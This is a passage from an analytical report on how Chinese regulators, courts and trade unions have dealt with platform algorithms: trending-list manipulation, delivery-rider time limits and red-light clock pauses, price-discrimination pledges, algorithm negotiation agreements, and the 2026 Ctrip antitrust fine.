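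The film premiere ranks above school meals despite having less than half the score. Either someone moved it by hand or the platform uses an unpublished factor. The phone's rank fits its score, but searches for it have risen almost sixteenfold while posts about it have barely increased. Real excitement would normally raise both, so the inspector should ask for the accounts behind the searches and check when they were created, which devices they use and whether their activity is coordinated.

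The log does not show who moved the film or why. Someone may have been doing a studio a favour, or an editor may have been carrying out the platform's duty to promote approved content. The log also does not show topics that staff removed before they reached the list. A better-funded phone company would have bought posts as well as searches. Wu Feng and Wang Bo (2025), in *从公共镜像到算法商品*, cite a gang in Henan province that ran more than 6,000 virtual phones and could supply several hundred thousand fake likes, comments and reposts a day.

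Wu and Wang also note that the platform decides what counts as a real user or a normal interaction before it calculates anything. It can filter fake traffic strictly when that traffic hurts its business and loosely when it helps, and the log will still be internally consistent. They find that platforms responded to the 2024 campaign by publishing general principles without the details, and that outsiders can hardly verify the logs.

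### The penalties of September 2025

The CAC's 2025 actions over trending lists concerned the lists' content. On 11 September it announced measures against Xiaohongshu for repeatedly giving prominence to celebrity news and trivial topics, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued preliminary findings following investigation into Xiaohongshu platform*. MLex's *China's RedNote platform penalized for content management failures* (2025) confirms that the Shanghai regulator imposed the penalty under the CAC's guidance. On 20 September the CAC announced similar action against Weibo and Kuaishou through its Beijing office, according to Li (2025) in *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment*.

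In all three cases, officials issued a warning, ordered corrections by a deadline and called for those responsible to be held to account. Reuters' *China fines Kuaishou, Weibo over content violations* (2025) mentions fines in its headline, but the story describes summonses, warnings and orders to correct. The other reports don't mention fines either.

The legal basis was the rules on the "ecosystem" of online content, in force since March 2020. Digital Policy Alert cites these rules in the Xiaohongshu case, and Li does so for Weibo and Kuaishou. Neither mentions the Provisions. This fits Article 32, which leaves breaches of the values duties to other laws and rules.

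None of the reports mentions the CAC accusing the platforms of selling places on the lists or faking popularity. A list could therefore follow its published formula, pass every check on its log and still break the rules because the public had been searching for celebrities. The companies seem to have understood this, since Weibo promised a task force, better algorithms and more prominence for topics of public value, and Kuaishou promised more diverse trending topics (Luo and Li, 2025, *Platforms punished for lack of oversight*).

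### Variety and positive energy

Officials present wider feeds and more positive energy as parts of the same project. At the March 2025 event, Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, described a scheme that had given media outlets more traffic and put more positive-energy topics on the trending list since 2024. The number of media-hosted topics in the top ten rose by 90% in the second half of 2024 from the previous period. For 2024 as a whole, media outlets were the source of 96% of the trending topics on current affairs.

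One can reasonably argue that the aims are compatible. By Wu and Wang's count, marketing and celebrity gossip filled more than 60% of places on trending lists, while subjects such as education, health care and the environment filled under 15%. If clicks and money produce such a list, giving public affairs more weight makes it more varied. Wang and Zhang make a similar case for feeds, proposing an initial boost for approved scientific sources so that their work reaches people who would otherwise never see it.

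The argument holds for topics but is much weaker for opinions. In *别让算法“锁”住青年婚育观* (2026), a dialogue in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, Fang Zengquan warns that algorithms trap young people in fearful or materialistic views of marriage. Fang, a Party secretary at Beijing Normal University, wants platforms to stop pushing one extreme view at the same users. But Fang also wants platforms to give extra traffic to creators with healthy views of marriage and to take down material that stirs up conflict between the sexes or exaggerates family disputes. Users might then see a wider variety of videos about marriage, but fewer that give reasons to avoid it.

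Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025) reports that Douyin and Bilibili removed creators associated with "lying flat" (opting out of competitive careers) for unspecified content violations. Meanwhile, major platforms promoted stories that encouraged young people in low-paid jobs to stay optimistic. A diversity score based on topics would barely change, since both kinds of video are about work.

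Boosting the same material for everyone also makes different people's feeds more alike. An official story inserted among cooking videos adds variety to one user's feed, but when it is inserted into a hundred million feeds, all those users get the same extra item. Whether that is a benefit depends on whether the goal is a shared public conversation or access to a range of views. Zhongguo Wangxin presents both results as successes, praising more diverse recommendations and declaring that the Party's voice has become the strongest online.

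The conflict is sharpest in trending lists, because a list ranked by popularity is supposed to show what people are interested in. Platforms may not manipulate the ranking, but their duty to present mainstream values requires them to depart from popularity. Disclosing these departures would help. If Weibo lists extra weight for media topics among its ranking factors and includes it in the score, an inspector can tell it apart from a secret favour, and users know that the list doesn't measure popularity alone.

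The Internet Society of China's standard requires the content and order of a trending list to be objective and fair, but it also requires platforms to review the list manually and filter out illegal material and anything unsuitable for wide publicity under policy documents. In practice, the list can be objective only about the topics that remain after filtering. Wu and Wang favour a strong role for official values, but they would label paid entries as advertising and suggest marking public-interest topics that receive extra traffic. The standard's clause on trending lists calls for neither label.

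## Algorithms that assign work and set prices

*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes how Meituan and Ele.me used algorithms to assign orders to riders and set delivery deadlines, with hefty fines for riders who were late. The two platforms then held almost 98% of the Chinese food delivery market.

A hypothetical order shows how this puts riders at risk. The limit is 30 minutes. The rider needs 5 minutes to reach the restaurant, 10 to wait for the food and 3 to find the customer's door, which leaves 12 minutes for a 3 km ride, or an average of 15 km/h. If the food is 4 minutes late, the rider has to average 22.5 km/h. Stopping for a minute at each of two red lights raises the speed needed for the rest of the ride to 30 km/h. The rider can't make the food or the lift come sooner, so can recover time only by speeding or running red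 lights. If the platform estimates riding times from past deliveries, riders who do this make the trip seem to take less time than it safely does, and later limits may be shorter.

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation based on dozens of interviews with riders, company employees and academics. Riders described running red lights to avoid fines and being given routes that went against traffic or through walls. The report quickly drew public anger, and state media joined in. Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible time", while Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, which critics saw as shifting the problem to customers.

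Sheehan and Du note that police detained riders who tried to organise strikes, even as the government wrote rules to address their complaints. In July 2021 seven agencies told platforms to assess riders with a "moderate" algorithm with looser limits instead of the "strictest algorithm". A month later the CAC published the draft Provisions, whose article on dispatch became Article 20.

The companies did respond. An employee of one of the two companies confirmed that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. Meituan's algorithm filing states that its order page shows the longest of four estimated delivery times, but even the longest can be too short.

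### What the 2024–25 campaign asked

The notice that opened the second algorithm campaign required platforms to stop cutting delivery times at riders' expense. They had to publish their rules for estimating times, calculating fees and planning routes, and give workers a way to appeal. The notice also banned charging people different prices for the same product based on traits such as age, occupation or spending level, and called for clear conditions on coupons.

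The 2024 checklist made the pricing rule testable by requiring that the original price of the same product be equal for all users. An official can check this with two phones, but the check detects only the simplest form of price discrimination. Suppose an app lists a hotel room at 500 yuan for everybody, then gives a new customer a 100 yuan coupon and a loyal customer a 20 yuan coupon. The app passes the test, but the loyal customer pays 80 yuan more. Whether this is an ordinary new-customer offer or big-data price discrimination depends on how the app chose who got which coupon, which an official can't tell from the displayed price.

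The first reported results were mostly about content. Yicai's editorial *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026) calls the campaign very effective, but it lists no results that would give delivery riders more time or lower prices for loyal customers.

### The negative list of January 2026

The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body whose office is the CAC, issued the trial negative list in January 2026. The list covers food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, online travel and ticketing. Yicai describes it as a set of red lines aimed mainly at opaque algorithms, algorithmic discrimination and collusion through algorithms, and as a move from general principles to specific prohibitions.

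On 3 February the CAC called in the platforms to press them to apply the list, according to Trivium China's *CAC unveils algorithm negative list for life services platforms* (2026). MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reports that representatives of 19 major platforms attended. Following the usual procedure, local cyberspace offices and other departments then required platforms to inspect and correct themselves.

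The CAC published its first results on 8 May. TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) reports that 14 platforms had carried out 63 measures and made 139 commitments, more than two for every measure. The companies included Meituan, Taobao's instant shopping service, JD.com and Didi. The reports do not cover what the other five platforms at the February meeting had done.

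Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) sets out the main points of the CAC's account:

- **Dispatch:** several platforms promised not to assign orders differently because of a worker's gender, age or previous order-taking history.
- **Time:** platforms had introduced more flexible delivery windows and largely ended fines for late deliveries.
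- **Price:** platforms promised not to charge different prices for the same product under identical transaction conditions on the basis of browsing history, willingness to pay, purchasing power, spending records or preferences.

The price pledge is broader than the checklist's test because it covers the reasons for a difference as well as the displayed price. Its weak point is the phrase "identical transaction conditions", since a platform could argue that a first order and a fiftieth order are made under different conditions. Qunar, a travel site, set up a task force on price transparency and discrimination against repeat customers and promised to keep better records, which inspectors could at least examine.

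Workers' Daily's *“算法向善”照进现实，骑手跑单更加从容* (2026) adds that platforms had limited how many orders a rider can carry at once, but does not give the limits, and that they had adjusted their fatigue-prevention systems. The newspaper belongs to the official trade union federation, which has a stake in these reforms succeeding.

The CAC complained of "selective rectification" and of platforms that would not act unless their competitors did. The second complaint is a real problem, because a delivery app that gives its riders ten more minutes may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule enforced on every platform removes that excuse.

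The CAC said it would organise special inspections "when necessary" and punish serious violations under existing laws and regulations. On 21 September, more than four months later, Yicai still described the inspections as a next step. The CAC does not appear to have published any results since, so there is no public evidence that they took place. The claim that platforms largely ended late fines therefore rests on the CAC's own statement and on what the companies told it.

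### Stopping the clock at red lights

The best-documented change for riders, pausing the delivery clock at red lights, came from outside the negative list. Xing and Zhang (2026) explain in *从“红灯停表”看算法向善*, a report for Xinhua, that the traffic police give Meituan live data on traffic-light timing. Meituan's system combines this with the rider's position, direction and route, and pauses the clock while the rider waits at a red light. Since 2022 the company had estimated the waiting time from past data and added it to the delivery time limit in advance. Suzhou connected its traffic data in July 2026, and Beijing, Wuxi and Zhenjiang followed.

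The market regulator in Beijing announced the change on 13 August after talks with riders, experts, legislators and three platforms. MLex's *China food-delivery giants ease algorithmic strain on riders amid regulatory push* (2026) identifies the platforms as Meituan, Taobao's service and JD.com. The trials began in parts of the city.

According to Meituan, the feature added time to 4.24 million orders in Beijing in the twelve weeks to 5 November, or roughly 50,000 a day. The average addition was 45 seconds, which is 2.5% of a 30-minute delivery. This is a modest gain, although it may be as much time as a rider would otherwise save by running a red light. Meituan does not give the total number of orders in the trial areas, so it isn't possible to calculate how often the feature added time.

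Workers' Daily reports an average of 71 seconds for the trial area in Suzhou and a 20.9% fall in red-light running at one delivery station there. The second figure is the most relevant one available because it measures what riders did, not what the software did. But it covers only one station, with no starting rate and no comparison station without the feature. Since 2025, Meituan has also paid riders a bonus for not running red lights, which makes the effect of the clock harder to isolate.

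Riders told Xing and Zhang about two faults. The clock does not stop at every traffic light, because only some junctions supply data. The clock also works only with the platform's own navigation, so riders who prefer another map have to switch between apps, and some have given up on the feature. Riders who spoke to Workers' Daily also complained about problems that don't involve traffic lights: wrong addresses, waits for office lifts, getting into housing compounds and temporary road closures.

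Taobao's service favours a longer time limit for the whole delivery. One of its managers told Xing and Zhang that platforms need a minimum time for each order, estimates that include stairs and lifts, and a way to appeal when something unexpected happens. The manager also said that some cities were testing a 30-minute minimum with good results. Taobao has an interest in promoting its method over Meituan's, but the argument is sound. Although precise red-light data handles one kind of delay very well, a general allowance covers delays that no sensor records.

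Beijing also tried to regulate delivery speed directly. A July rule from the city's commerce bureau and other agencies forbids platforms to recommend illegal routes, and riders told Workers' Daily that such routes had disappeared. The rule also requires platforms to calculate delivery times from an average speed no higher than the legal maximum. The August measures, reported in CCTV's *探索“红灯停表”等 京沪共治外卖平台“内卷式”竞争* (2026), set the average speed for this calculation at 15 km/h for electric bicycles.

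A rider who never exceeds 15 km/h can average 15 km/h only by never slowing down. Pausing the clock at lights solves part of this problem, but riders must still slow down for corners, pedestrians and crowded lanes. A platform could therefore comply with the rule and still set a time that a law-abiding rider cannot meet.

The same measures provide that orders delayed by a slow kitchen will not affect a rider's service score. This is sensible, but it implies that other late deliveries can still lower the score. If a low score brings a rider worse orders or smaller bonuses, lateness reduces the rider's income even without a fine.

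### Algorithm negotiation

The Central Social Work Department, a Party body, also took part in the effort that dealt with 8 major platforms in 2025 and 25 in 2026. Shen Wei reports that its spokesman, Zhao Shitang, said unreasonable dispatch and unclear pay rules had improved, but Zhao gave no measurements.

The All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the country's only legal union organisation, promoted algorithm negotiation, in which a platform and worker representatives discuss dispatch, pay and penalty rules and sign an agreement. The federation and other departments issued trial guidelines for these talks in 2026. By 10 November, 18 platforms in freight, ride-hailing, food delivery and courier services had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers, according to Xinhua's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026).

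They contain more specific terms than the CAC's May statement. China Youth Net's *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万* (2026) gives these examples:

| Company | Promise |
|---|---|
| Meituan, Taobao's service | End all fines for late delivery |
| Huolala (freight) | Cut its overall commission to about 9% |
| SF Express (courier) | Announce major changes to pay at least 30 days ahead |
| Didi, T3 (ride-hailing) | Include the local minimum hourly wage in contract terms |
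| T3 | Answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours |
| ZTO (courier) | Identify and review malicious complaints |

A worker can check several of these without seeing any code. A driver knows whether an appeal took 72 hours, and a courier knows whether a pay change came with 30 days' notice. Whether pay meets the minimum wage is less clear, because it depends on whether waiting between rides counts as working time. A driver who earns 60 yuan in two hours of trips and waits for two more hours makes 15 yuan an hour if waiting counts and 30 if it doesn't.

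The published accounts include little about how the worker representatives were chosen or what they failed to obtain. In *让外卖员们不再为算法所困*, a comment in *Science and Technology Daily*, Sun (2026) welcomes the results but argues that they need monitoring and follow-up so that people can enforce the terms and hold companies to account. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, told *Workers' Daily* that worker representatives should take part when platforms design dispatch rules, which would give them influence before the rules take effect.

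### The market regulator and the Ctrip case

The State Administration for Market Regulation imposed the largest penalty. On 25 July 2026 it ordered Trip.com Group, which runs the travel platform Ctrip, to pay 5.179 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) breaks this down into a fine of 3.521 billion yuan and 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains. The company also had to refund about 122 million yuan it had taken from hotels' deposits.

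Algorithms were central to how Ctrip enforced its demands on hotels, although they were not the offence itself. *A costly trip*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that Ctrip required some hotels to sell rooms only through its platform and others to give it prices that matched or beat those they gave its rivals. Automated tools monitored prices elsewhere and prompted hotels to adjust theirs. Ctrip sometimes cut a hotel's price in its system without the hotel's consent. Hotels that resisted could fall in the search rankings, receive less traffic or disappear from the platform.

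The victims in this case were mainly hotels and competing platforms, and the tools pushed room prices down. The regulator rejected Ctrip's defence that this helped consumers, reasoning that short-term prices are only part of consumer welfare. Because the case did not concern big-data price discrimination, the fine does not show that officials have punished anyone for charging loyal customers more.

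The case shows how thoroughly officials can investigate an algorithm. They inspected the company's premises, analysed more than 10,000 gigabytes of data, collected evidence from hotels and competitors, read technical documents and code, and consulted outside experts. Self-inspection followed by a month of checks is a much lighter procedure.

The money involved is also on another scale:

| Case or rule | Fine | Share of turnover in China |
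|---|---|---|
| The Provisions | Up to 100,000 yuan | Not linked to turnover |
| Rules on platform pricing, April 2026 | Up to 2 million yuan for serious restrictions on merchants | Not linked to turnover |
| Meituan, 2021 | 3.44 billion yuan | 3% |
| Ctrip, 2026 | 3.52 billion yuan | 7.5% |
| Alibaba, 2021 | 18.2 billion yuan | 4% |

Ctrip's fine alone is about 35,000 times the maximum under the Provisions. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the Anti-Monopoly Law's rules on abuse of dominance apply only to dominant companies and require much more proof. The Provisions' pricing rules require no proof of dominance or harm to competition, but their maximum fine is small for a large platform.

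Xin reports in *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination* that the market regulator and the CAC also issued measures on platforms' internal rules. The measures forbid charging different prices for the same goods under similar conditions. In January 2026 a State Council competition body began investigating the food delivery market, according to Xinhua's *China launches market competition investigation into food delivery industry* (2026). Yicai reports that in September Beijing's market regulator opened a case against Fliggy, Meituan, Tongcheng and Tujia over high commissions and opaque algorithms in travel booking.

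### Who can take credit

| Change | Who announced or arranged it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No dispatch by age or gender, no pricing by browsing history | CAC, May | Companies' promises |
| End of late fines | CAC, May; trade unions, November | Official and company statements |
| Clock stops at red lights | Suzhou traffic police and Meituan, July; Beijing market regulator, August | Usage figures and riders' accounts |
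| No illegal routes in Beijing | City commerce bureau and other agencies, July | Riders' accounts |
| Lower freight commission at Huolala | Trade unions, November | Company's promise |
| End of Ctrip's demands on hotels | Market regulator, July | Penalty decision and company's plan |

The CAC can most credibly take credit for the pledges on dispatch and pricing, because companies made them in response to its list. These changes are also among the least supported by evidence.

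The end of late fines is the hardest change to attribute. The CAC reported in May that platforms had largely ended them, and six months later the unions credited negotiation with ending them completely at Meituan and Taobao's service. Both accounts could be true if the CAC got most of the fines removed and the unions got the rest removed, along with a signed commitment that makes it harder to bring them back. Other pressures may also have contributed, since the Central Social Work Department had been working on platform algorithms since 2025 and public criticism of the fines goes back to 2020. The best evidence of why the companies dropped the fines would be their internal decisions, which nobody has published.

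The courts have played a smaller part so far. On 9 September the Supreme People's Court published a case that treated devices for snatching orders before other riders can take them as unfair competition. This protects honest riders from cheats but does not restrict the platform's own algorithm. Liu Jing, an official in the court's first civil division, went further, proposing to Xing and Zhang that regulators use outside auditors to examine the systems, main parameters and operating data, with a duty to protect trade secrets.

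Platforms may have made some changes simply because they benefit from them. One delivery platform now assigns orders to freelance riders based on how many orders each rider already has, how well a new order fits the route and when the food will be ready, so tapping first no longer secures an order. Riders told Workers' Daily that they get better orders and no longer have to stare at their phones. The platform also benefits from fewer wasted kilometres and fewer late meals, and Shen Jianfeng calls the change a routine adjustment to the industry's development.
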